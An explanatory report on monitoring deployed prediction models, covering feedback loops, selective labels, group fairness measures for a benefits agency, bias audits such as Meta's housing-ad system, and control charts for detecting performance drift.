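An organisation can misjudge its model even when it sees every outcome, because its decisions can change those outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of an unplanned return within 30 days, so that 400 would return without extra help. Because of the prediction, the hospital gives all 1,000 follow-up care, which halves the risk, and 200 return. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will think the model predicted twice the true risk, even though it helped to prevent 200 returns.

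The hospital can't simply excuse the model on these grounds, because a bad model could produce the same figures:

| | Accurate model, useful care | Inaccurate model, useless care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted risk | 40% | 40% |
| True risk without follow-up | 40% | 20% |
| True risk with follow-up | 20% | 20% |
| Returns among 1,000 patients with follow-up | 200 | 200 |
| Expected returns among 100 patients without follow-up | 40 | 20 |

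Withholding the care from 100 patients, as in the last row, would answer the question, but if the care works, doing so would cause about 20 extra returns. This would be easier to justify if the hospital had only 900 appointments, because 100 patients would go without one anyway and could be chosen by lottery.

Retraining the model on the raw outcomes could cause harm. The new version would predict a 20% risk for these patients. If the hospital then cancelled their follow-up care, 400 of them would return.

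Another option is to compare patients just above and just below the risk score at which follow-up care begins, a method called regression discontinuity. If the cut-off is 30%, patients with predicted risks of 29% and 31% are almost the same, but only the second group gets follow-up care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the method to models that keep learning. Regression discontinuity avoids refusing care at random, but its evidence is strongest near the cut-off and may not apply to patients with a 40% risk.

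Decisions can also make predictions come true. If a lender charges people with poor scores more interest, the higher payments may push some of them into default, and the model will then look more accurate than it is.

#### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared ways of monitoring a similar model in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023, published 2024). After seeing a patient's predicted risk, a clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. If clinicians give more follow-up to high-risk patients, fewer of the patients predicted to return will do so, and the model's predictions that patients will stay well will look more accurate than they are.

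The researchers considered three monitoring criteria. The first requires that, on average, enough of the model's predictions would be correct under each care option. The second requires the same within chosen groups of patients. The third requires that predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks in any group, beyond a small tolerance. A hospital could check each one using data from ordinary practice or from patients whom it assigns to follow-up partly at random, which makes six procedures:

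| Criterion | With random assignment | With ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Every patient needs some chance of each option | The same, plus complete records and a preliminary study of how clinicians choose |
| Accuracy within groups | As above | As above |
| No over-confident predictions | No extra assumption | Complete records, but no preliminary study |

"Complete records" means the data include everything that influences both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. For the first two criteria, the procedures weight each outcome by the inverse of the patient's chance of receiving the care they received, much as the benefits agency weights its review sample. This weighting becomes difficult when clinicians trust the model so much that hardly any high-risk patients go without follow-up.

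Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients, using control charts, which add up evidence of a problem until it crosses a limit. They set the limits so that a sound model would have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points. They then simulated 12 scenarios in which the model got worse at time 500. The scenarios varied in how far true risks shifted (10 or 20 percentage points), which care option was affected, and whether the problem involved all patients, a group the charts tracked, or a group they didn't.

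They also tried a naive chart that ignored the effect of follow-up care. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for everyone, largely because follow-up care had already lowered the chart's accuracy figure before anything went wrong, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. The same bias can cause too many false alarms or too few, so a hospital could not rely on the chart.

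Among the procedures that corrected for care, the check for over-confidence was consistently the most likely to detect the problem. Its advantage tended to be larger when the problem was small or affected fewer patients. Random assignment sped up detection when the problem affected patients with follow-up, who were less common in ordinary practice, but slowed it when the problem affected patients without follow-up. It made little difference to the over-confidence check, and the researchers consider using that check with ordinary data a reasonable choice for this model.

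That is encouraging because the hospital would not have to randomise care. But the simulated records were complete. In a real hospital, a nurse might arrange follow-up because a patient lives alone, which the data may not show. An alarm from this check can also be hard to interpret, because it may come from a very small group or from a model that was over-confident from the start.

### When the model changes the people it can't observe

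Selective labels and altered outcomes can occur together. A loan may improve one borrower's credit history and damage another's, so each version of the lender's model affects who applies next and what their credit histories look like. Researchers call this performative prediction. Earlier work, which assumed that the lender sees every outcome, showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react mildly enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. A model is stable if the lender has no reason to change it given the applicants who result from its use.

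*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score and learns only whether those people repay. In the simplest example, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a characteristic that the model counts against them. The lender approves the other tenth, sees them all repay, and retrains the model on that data. The retrained model relies on the characteristic even more, although the population never changes.

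Their solution uses real outcomes for approved applicants and a cautious range for the rest. It assumes that the chance of repayment changes only gradually between similar people. If $\alpha(x')$ is the repayment rate among approved applicants with characteristics $x'$, then the rate for refused applicants with characteristics $x$ satisfies

$$\alpha(x') - L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x') + L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

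Here $\lVert x - x'\rVert$ is the distance between the two sets of characteristics and $L$ is the fastest rate at which repayment can change. For example, suppose 70% of approved applicants with a credit score of 60 repay, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. Then between 60% and 80% of refused applicants with a score of 50 would repay. The lender retrains the model using the values in this range that would make the model's errors largest. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the resulting models stay within a limited distance of the stable model that full information would produce. The distance shrinks as the ranges narrow.

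The method was tested in a lending simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to a width of about 8 percentage points (16% to 24%). The method performed almost as well as a lender who could see every outcome. Training only on approved applicants did worse, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped. A standard statistical correction failed badly, probably because it requires every applicant to have some chance of approval.

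The weak point is $L$, because a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn it from the people it approves. Estimating $L$ takes expert knowledge or random exceptions to the cut-off. With 2,000 random approvals, a deliberately cautious estimate of $L$ was about twice the true value, and the model's error hardly rose. With 200, the estimate was about three times the true value. The guarantees also assume unlimited data, and a stable model can still perform poorly.

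### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

An organisation can estimate accuracy from existing data while it waits for outcomes, for example by reweighting past test results to match the current mix of applicants. Suppose a lender's model was right about 95% of salaried applicants and 85% of self-employed ones in past tests. If the ratio of salaried to self-employed applicants moves from 80:20 to 60:40, estimated accuracy falls from 93% to 91%.

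Accuracy can also be estimated from the model's own confidence. If the model gives its predictions an average probability of 90%, and such probabilities have been reliable in the past, about 90% of the predictions should be right. But *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) warns that deep-learning models tend to overstate their confidence, often more so when some outcomes are rare. The paper's tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each type of outcome. Such adjustments often stop working when the data change, according to *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), and that is when an organisation most needs them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on the model under evaluation, and adds a second, general-purpose model.

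Both approaches are practical to run every day, and a sudden fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to review more decisions. A steady estimate is much weaker evidence that accuracy has held. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes.

That assumption fails if, for example, the government raises the benefits agency's income limit from €1,500 to €1,600 a month and nobody updates the model. The same people apply with the same incomes, and the model gives them the same scores with the same confidence, so both methods would still give an accuracy estimate of 97.4%. But if 3,000 people the agency was previously right to refuse are now entitled to the benefit, wrong refusals rise from 1,000 to 4,000 a year and accuracy falls to 94.4%. A random review of 500 refusals would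 find about 100 mistakes instead of 25, if the reviewers use the new limit.

If living costs rise sharply, loan applicants may start to default more often than earlier applicants with the same recorded incomes and credit histories. Rechecking their files would not reveal the change. The lender would probably first notice it through missed payments, some months after approving the loans.

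## Measuring differences in treatment between groups

An overall error rate can stay low while errors affect one group much more than another. At the benefits agency, 5% of refusals are wrong, but Group B receives 375 of the 1,000 wrong refusals despite making up a fifth of claimants. The size of the measured difference depends on which rates the agency compares.

### Four comparisons on the same claims

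These figures all come from the same 100,000 decisions:

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's | What the agency needs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Refusals among all claimants | 18.75% | 25.0% | 1.33 | Decisions only |
| Wrong refusals among entitled people | 0.97% | 2.5% | 2.58 | Reviews of refusals and approvals |
| Wrong refusals among all refusals | 4.2% | 7.5% | 1.80 | Reviews of refusals |
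| Wrong approvals among people not entitled | 7.9% | 7.5% | 0.96 | Reviews of refusals and approvals |

The refusal rate measures how often each group goes without the benefit, whatever the reason. The rate of wrong refusals among entitled people is the risk that someone with a valid claim will be refused. It is the most important of the four measures for an agency whose job is to pay people what the law entitles them to. The share of refusals that are wrong measures how reliable a refusal is. It also helps reviewers plan their work, because checking 100 refusals from each group would find seven or eight mistakes in Group B and about four in Group A.

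The system wrongly approves people who are not entitled at about the same rate in both groups, so its extra mistakes in Group B are refusals of people who are entitled. One possible explanation is that members of Group B more often have jobs with one-off payments, like the payment that led to the wrong refusal of claim 048213.

Ratios also depend on whether the agency counts good outcomes or bad ones. Group B's approval rate is 75%, against 81.25% for Group A, so the ratio is 0.92, above the US threshold of 0.80. Among entitled people, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, even though those in Group B are over two and a half times as likely to be refused as those in Group A. When bad outcomes are rare, a ratio of good outcomes will hide almost any difference between the groups, so the agency should publish the counts behind its ratios.

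The gap in refusals alone isn't enough to tell whether the agency treats Group B unfairly, because a smaller share of Group B's claimants are entitled. But the agency also refuses some claimants who are entitled, so the difference in entitlement doesn't prove that it treats the groups fairly.

Even the comparison among entitled people depends on how the agency defines entitlement. If the rules accept only formal payslips, and Group B's members are more likely to do casual work, reviewers who apply the rules correctly will classify some people in real need as not entitled and count the decisions to refuse them as correct. That may be a good reason to change the rules, but checking individual decisions against those rules will not reveal the problem.

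### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the agency improves its system until it wrongly refuses 1% of entitled people and wrongly approves 7.5% of people who aren't entitled, in both groups. The other two measures would still differ. If $e$ is the share of a group that is entitled, $w$ the rate of wrong refusals among entitled people and $a$ the rate of wrong approvals among the rest, then

$$\text{refusal rate} = ew + (1-e)(1-a)$$

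$$\text{share of refusals that are wrong} = \frac{ew}{ew + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If 80.5% of Group A and 75% of Group B were entitled, the refusal rates would be 18.8% and 23.9%. About 4.3% of Group A's refusals would be wrong, compared with 3.1% of Group B's. Group A could then complain that its refusals were less reliable, although entitled people in both groups would run the same risk of being refused. As long as entitlement rates differ between the groups, the agency can equalise all the error measures only if it never refuses an entitled person, and even then the refusal rates would differ.

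Forcing the refusal rates to match would create new errors. To bring Group B's rate down to 18.75%, the agency would have to approve another 1,250 of its claims. Even if it began with all 375 people it had wrongly refused, the other 875 would not be entitled. It could instead raise Group A's rate to 25% by refusing another 5,000 people, which researchers call levelling down. Only 1,225 of Group A's approvals are wrong, so at least 3,775 entitled people would lose their benefit, and nobody in Group B would gain anything.

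The agency has to decide which measure matters most before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the most flattering one. For benefits, there is a strong case for comparing how often entitled people in each group are refused. The agency should still check each group's overall refusal rate every week, since it is easy to calculate and a sudden change in the gap between groups is a reason to review more claims.

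### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing groups takes more reviews than estimating a rate for all claimants. If the agency reviews 1,000 refusals in proportion to group size, only 250 will come from Group B. At the true error rates, the 95% interval for the gap between the groups in the share of refusals that were wrong would run from -0.2 to 6.9 percentage points, so the agency could not rule out a gap of zero. Reviewing 600 refusals from Group A and 400 from Group B, as in the earlier example, narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 6.4 points.

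The same 1,000 reviews give clearer evidence of a gap among entitled people, which is 1.5 points with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.5. The evidence is clearer because the agency knows exactly how many people it refused in each group, and because Group B's higher refusal rate and higher share of wrong refusals both widen the gap.

Estimates for smaller groups are less precise because the sample includes fewer of their cases. Suppose 40 of the 400 reviews in Group B concern disabled women, and 3 of those 40 refusals are wrong. The estimated error rate is 7.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to 20%. If a group is small enough, the agency can review every refusal. For a group with 50 refusals a year, this would take only 25 hours. The agency can also combine several years of reviews, provided the system hasn't changed much during that time.

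Checking one characteristic at a time can miss serious differences. For example, suppose four groups each have the same number of refusals, and 10% of refusals are wrong for older women and younger men, but only 2% for younger women and older men. The rate would be 6% for women, men, older people and younger people. An agency that checked sex and age separately would see no gap, although some claimants face five times the error rate of others.

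Checking every combination of characteristics isn't realistic. Five characteristics with three values each produce 243 groups, or about four reviews per group in a sample of 1,000. If the agency tested each group separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect about 12 false alarms even if it treated everyone alike. Repeating a test every month also makes false alarms more likely. A sensible compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints and on what caseworkers know, and to draw a fresh sample to check any other pattern that appears.

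### When nobody has recorded the group

All these comparisons require the agency to know each person's group, but many organisations never ask. An agency can ask claimants directly, link its files to another dataset or infer group membership from names and addresses. Each method distorts the result differently.

#### Asking people

Self-reported group membership is usually the most accurate for people who answer, but those who distrust the agency may not answer. Suppose the agency asks after the decision, and in Group B 80% of approved claimants answer but only 60% of refused ones do. Group B's measured refusal rate falls from 25% to 20%. If response rates in Group A don't depend on the decision, the measured gap shrinks from 6.25 percentage points to 1.25. If refused claimants in Group B were more likely to answer than approved ones, the measured gap would be too large. Asking on the claim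 form, before anyone knows the outcome, avoids most of this bias, although some people will fear that their answer could affect the decision.

#### Linking to other records

A statistics office can match claimants to a census or population register and return only totals for each group. In 2024 the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit used this approach to examine checks by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO had used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used type of education, age and distance to the parents' home, but not ethnicity. Totals from Statistics Netherlands nevertheless showed that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented among those selected.

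Linking records tends to miss recent migrants, people who move often and people whose names officials spell in several ways. If those people also suffer more wrong refusals, the measured gap between groups will be too small. Matching claimants to the wrong people usually shrinks the measured gap too, because it puts some claimants in the wrong group.

#### Inferring membership from names and addresses

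Where neither method is possible, analysts in the US often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each group with where each group lives:

$$P(B \mid s, z) = \frac{P(B \mid s)\,P(z \mid B)}{P(A \mid s)\,P(z \mid A) + P(B \mid s)\,P(z \mid B)}$$

Here $s$ is the surname and $z$ the area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to Group B, and 2% of all Group B members live in a certain area, compared with 1% of all Group A members. Someone with that surname in that area has a 57% chance of belonging to Group B. The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are spread evenly across areas.

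If the mistakes are unrelated to the agency's decisions, they make the gap look smaller. For example, if 30% of the people the method places in Group B belong to Group A, and 10% of those it places in Group A belong to Group B, the measured refusal rates become 23.1% and 19.4%. The gap falls from 6.25 percentage points to 3.75.

But mistakes in inferring people's groups are often related to the decisions. People the method places in Group B tend to live where many of Group B's members live. If a badly run local office there refuses too many people from both groups, the analysis will count part of that local problem as a difference between groups and overstate the gap. So an agency can't assume that inferred data give a cautious estimate. It should test the method on a sample of claimants who have reported their group, and it should never use a guess about a person's ethnicity to decide their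 claim.

### The EU's wider permission to use sensitive data

European data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change was in force by 29 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A benefits agency that buys its model can therefore check its own decisions for ethnic bias without waiting for the vendor.

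The new Article 4a permits this only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also:

- limit reuse, and protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms
- restrict access to authorised people and document it
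- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why it needed the data

Some of these conditions can hinder monitoring. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to involve an outside auditor or a statistics office. Early deletion protects claimants, but it could prevent the agency from rechecking old decisions by group if it discovers a fault later. The agency could at least keep the totals for each group, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals from them.

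Article 4a also states that it does not oblige these organisations to look for bias. An agency can still choose not to check whether it wrongly refuses more people from an ethnic minority, unless another law requires it to.

### Why risk-based checks need a random comparison

Agencies often use a model to decide whom to investigate. If the model selects one group more often, the agency may argue that this group makes more false claims. The agency's investigation results can't show whether this is true, because they cover only the people the model selected.

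Suppose the benefits agency uses a fraud model to check some of its 80,000 approvals, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approvals | 65,000 | 15,000 |
| Approvals the model selects for checking | 2,600 (4%) | 1,800 (12%) |
| Wrong approvals found | 260 (10%) | 180 (10%) |
| All wrong approvals | 1,225 (1.9%) | 375 (2.5%) |
| Share of wrong approvals found | 21% | 48% |
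| Rightly approved people who face a check | 3.7% | 11.1% |

The model selects Group B's claims for investigation three times as often as the other group's, although they are only a third more likely to be wrong. A person in Group B whose claim is entirely proper is also three times as likely to be investigated. The agency can fill in only the first three rows from its investigations, and those rows look fair because one investigation in ten finds a wrong approval in each group.

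A random sample of approvals would reveal this. If the agency checked 1,000 in each group, it would find on average 19 wrong approvals in Group A and 25 in Group B. That is far too few to measure the difference precisely, but the 95% interval for the ratio of Group B's error rate to Group A's, about 0.7 to 2.4, excludes a threefold difference. Without the random sample, the agency might also retrain its model on the investigation results. Group B accounts for 41% of the wrong approvals the investigations found but only 23% of those that exist, so the new model could direct even more checks at Group B.

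US tax audits are a well-documented example. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2023) inferred it from names and locations. Using data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

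The range comes from two ways of using the inferred probabilities. Weighting each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black gives the lower figure, and fitting a line to the relationship between that probability and the audit rate gives the higher one. The true ratio lies between them if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same probability, and if audits increase with the probability within each racial group. The researchers checked this using voter records from North Carolina, where people report their race.

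Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers. The IRS also audits some taxpayers at random for research, so the researchers could simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Black claimants would not have been audited at a higher rate if the IRS had selected the returns with the most underreported tax, but they tended to be when it selected for wrongly claimed credits or tried to avoid audits that find nothing. The disparity therefore seems to come largely from what the IRS was trying to find, which nobody could have established from its ordinary audits alone.

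Sweden's Social Insurance Agency checked benefit claims by parents who stay home with sick children, selecting some claims at random and others with a model. In 2024 the news organisations Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet analysed data on these checks and reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, migrants and people on low incomes.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta is one of the few companies that have had to measure group differences for years under outside supervision. The requirement came from a lawsuit in which the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements on Facebook. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, a settlement in June 2022 required Meta to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and to build a system to reduce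 disparities between groups in who saw the ads.

This Variance Reduction System compares the people who could see an advertisement, given the advertiser's choices, with those who do see it. For each advertisement, the difference is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \lvert E_g - D_g \rvert$$

where $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to the eligible audience, and $D_g$ is its share of the times Meta showed this one. If men and women each have a 50% share of the first, but men get 40% of the second and women 60%, the variance is 10%. The system then adjusts the advertiser's bids to shift who sees the advertisement.

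The settlement set targets for the share of advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that checked Meta's figures, gives the results for May to August 2024:

| Variance within | Target, 300 or more views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
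| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. The margins for race had also grown since an earlier Guidehouse report, which covered a period starting in September 2023 and gave comparable figures of 81.3% and 58.8% for 300 or more views.

Guidehouse's recalculated figures matched Meta's exactly, but it used totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculation process on artificial data. Meta counted people as members of a racial group if BISG gave them at least a 50% probability of belonging to it, and Guidehouse found that the race results were sensitive to this cut-off. Some views were missing because Meta didn't know the user's sex or area, but there were too few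 of them to change the verdict. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

#### What the targets left out

The targets themselves had larger weaknesses. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes them for requiring Meta to balance ad views rather than the number of people who saw each ad. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

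The targets also gave small and large advertisements the same weight. The researchers estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in. In that sample, a company that left out the largest 19%, as the 81% target for race allows, could exempt 79% of all views from the target. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's checks would not necessarily have revealed it.

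The researchers also tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of advertisements with a budget of $20 each. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on. This makes those advertisements look closer to the baseline than they may have been.

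On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people when Meta's system was on, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less, which is an example of levelling down. When the researchers split the advertising budget instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

Meta has also applied the system voluntarily to job and credit advertisements, for which it had no binding targets. In a small test, the hair-product advertisement reached an audience that was 43–44% Black when labelled as housing and 55–60% Black when labelled as a job or credit advertisement, close to the 60–65% without the system.

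The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives 27 June 2026 as the end date for court oversight, so that period is over. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five verification reports, the latest covering the months to August 2024. The page therefore has no results for the last 22 months of oversight.

### Fairness fixes when the supplier controls the model

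An organisation that finds a gap between groups may be unable to change the model because a supplier controls it. It can still adjust the model's outputs, for example by using a different threshold for each group, although treating people differently by group may be illegal. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on a system that predicts which college students will fail to complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer help.

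The researchers used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and built their own model as a stand-in for the supplier's. They treated it as a closed box and tested the fixes on 42,138 records. In this setting, predicting that a struggling student will succeed can do harm, because the student then gets no call from an adviser.

Three of the fixes had these effects:

| Fix | Effect on the measured gap | Effect on students |
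|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds to equalise how often the system flags each group | Flag rates nearly equal | About half of all students flagged, when advisers can handle roughly 8–25% |
| Changed predictions to recognise successful men and women equally often | Gap fell from 3.5 points to 0.3 | Struggling women missed rose from 56% to 84%, and struggling men from 41% to 73% |
| Corrections in favour of the smaller residency group | Gap in predicted success rose from 16 points to 20 | Struggling international students missed rose from 56% to 77% |

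The fix for men and women is the most worrying, because a manager who saw only the gap would think it had worked. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre". The residency fix failed because the software treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, although the model already predicted success for them more often. A fourth fix had the same flaw. When the researchers set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, the gap fell to 8.6 points, but the system missed more struggling domestic students.

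The remaining two fixes changed little. One altered 23 predictions in the test by age, and none by gender or residency.

Results for the smallest group were close to meaningless. Only 42 students in the test had "unknown" gender, a category that combined non-binary students with those who had not answered. Three fixes appeared to raise the share of successful students recognised in this group from 66.7% to 72.2%. The reported rates imply that 18 of the 42 students succeeded, so the increase came from recognising one more student.

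The study covers one college, and the researchers don't expect its exact error rates to apply elsewhere. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods and chose to define disadvantage by group size, so the residency result is better evidence of how easily an organisation can misapply a fix than of a flaw in the published methods. Still, a benefits agency that adjusts its threshold for Group B should afterwards recount wrong refusals and wrong approvals in both groups, as well as checking whether the gap has closed.

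### Checking individual hiring decisions for bias

Group measures can show that a hiring system disadvantages women, but not which women it wrongly rejected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a check for each decision. An auditor changes the applicant's protected characteristics, such as sex and race, to those of the favoured group, keeps the qualifications the same and runs the model again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the auditor flags the decision for human review.

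Barach tested this on US census data and on data about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Both datasets are public, and neither contains hiring decisions. In the census test, an income above $50,000 stood in for passing the first round of hiring, and 0.9% of decisions were rejections that the swap would reverse. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of these rejections, compared with 6% for random review.

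That comparison overstates how well the method works, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that the swap reverses, and then measures how well the size of the swap's effect identifies such decisions. An auditor who has run the swap can list every reversed rejection without ranking anything. The test doesn't establish whether the flagged people were better qualified than those the model accepted.

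Some of the census results are also hard to reconcile with the described method. If the auditor gives everyone the characteristics of the favoured group, men's sex should not affect their scores in the comparison. But Barach reports that protected characteristics raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average, which would make more sense if the auditor had compared men with an average applicant.

The check also misses bias that works through other information. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still below the 80% threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women and which the check treats as legitimate.

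This would be a serious limitation at the benefits agency if its model had no field for group membership, because the check would have nothing to swap and would flag no claims. The model would still wrongly refuse Group B's claims more often if the payroll feed counted one-off payments as regular income and Group B's members received more of those payments. A reviewer could find that mistake by checking the payslips.

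## Detecting change over time and setting alarms

An error rate estimated from March's sample may be wrong by September, so the agency has to keep measuring and decide which changes call for action. Monthly figures go up and down by chance even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. The agency will waste time on false alarms if it reacts to every bad month, but if errors really have increased, it will refuse more entitled people while it waits to be certain.

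### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the agency tests every month whether its error rate has risen, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and each month's data are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$$

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even if the model is stable. With weekly tests, the chance of a false alarm is over 99%.

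Dashboards often repeat a test on overlapping data. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) evaluated a common method for monitoring an AI grader, which retests the gap between its scores and human scores whenever a new score arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In runs with a real change, 16 of 60 "detections" came before the change.

The agency could divide the 5% among 24 monthly tests, allowing each a 0.2% chance of a false alarm. But each test would then detect only large changes, and the agency would have to know in advance when it would stop testing.

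### Control charts

Factories and hospitals have long used control charts to detect change. A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, explain that the limits should separate "common-cause" variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a stable process, from "special-cause" variation, which means that something has changed.

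Suppose the agency reviews 100 randomly chosen refusals a month. At an error rate of 5%, it finds five wrong refusals on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the alarm would go off at 12 or more wrong refusals. Chance alone would trigger it about once in 20 years. But if the error rate rises to 8%, the count would reach 12 in only about one month in ten, so the agency would take about ten months on average to notice.

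A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes faster because it adds up the monthly excesses:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - K)$$

Here $x_t$ is this month's count, $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $K$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so good months long ago can't hide a recent problem. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $H$. With $\mu_0 = 5$, $K = 1$ and $H = 9$, nine months might look like this:

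| Month | Wrong refusals in 100 reviews | Count minus 6 | CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | +2 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | +2 | 10 (alarm) |

No single month comes near 12, but together the months trigger the alarm. With these settings, the chart takes about five months on average to detect a rise from 5% to 8%, and gives a false alarm about once in 14 years. The rise means about 50 extra wrong refusals a month, so about 250 more people are wrongly refused before the alarm, compared with almost 500 under the single-month limit. The agency can run a second sum to detect falls in the count, which may be good news but can also mean that reviewers have become less careful.

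#### Trading delay against false alarms

A higher threshold or a larger allowance reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, measured this trade-off for the US Food and Drug Administration. They simulated a daily performance score that dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05:

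| Threshold H, in standard deviations | Allowance K, in standard deviations | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1.0 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1.0 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The delays in the last two rows are long because the allowance of 1.0 is larger than the drop of 0.6 standard deviations, so the chart raises an alarm only after a run of unusually bad days. Organisations typically set $K$ to half the change they want to detect.

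The chart also needs an initial period in which the system works properly. If 5% of refusals were already wrong when the agency started the chart, the chart's baseline will stay at 5%. The agency therefore needs a separate limit on the share of wrong refusals it will accept.

A CUSUM can also track figures that require no reviews. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied one to the share of scans that a breast-cancer model classified as negative. It detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The benefits agency could chart its daily refusal rate in the same way, but the rate would not change if wrong refusals and wrong approvals rose or fell by the same amount.

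#### Changes that don't come from the model

A performance figure sometimes changes because the cases have changed rather than the model. For example, errors might rise every January because seasonal workers apply. Feng and colleagues propose predicting such seasonal patterns and charting only the difference between the actual and predicted figures.

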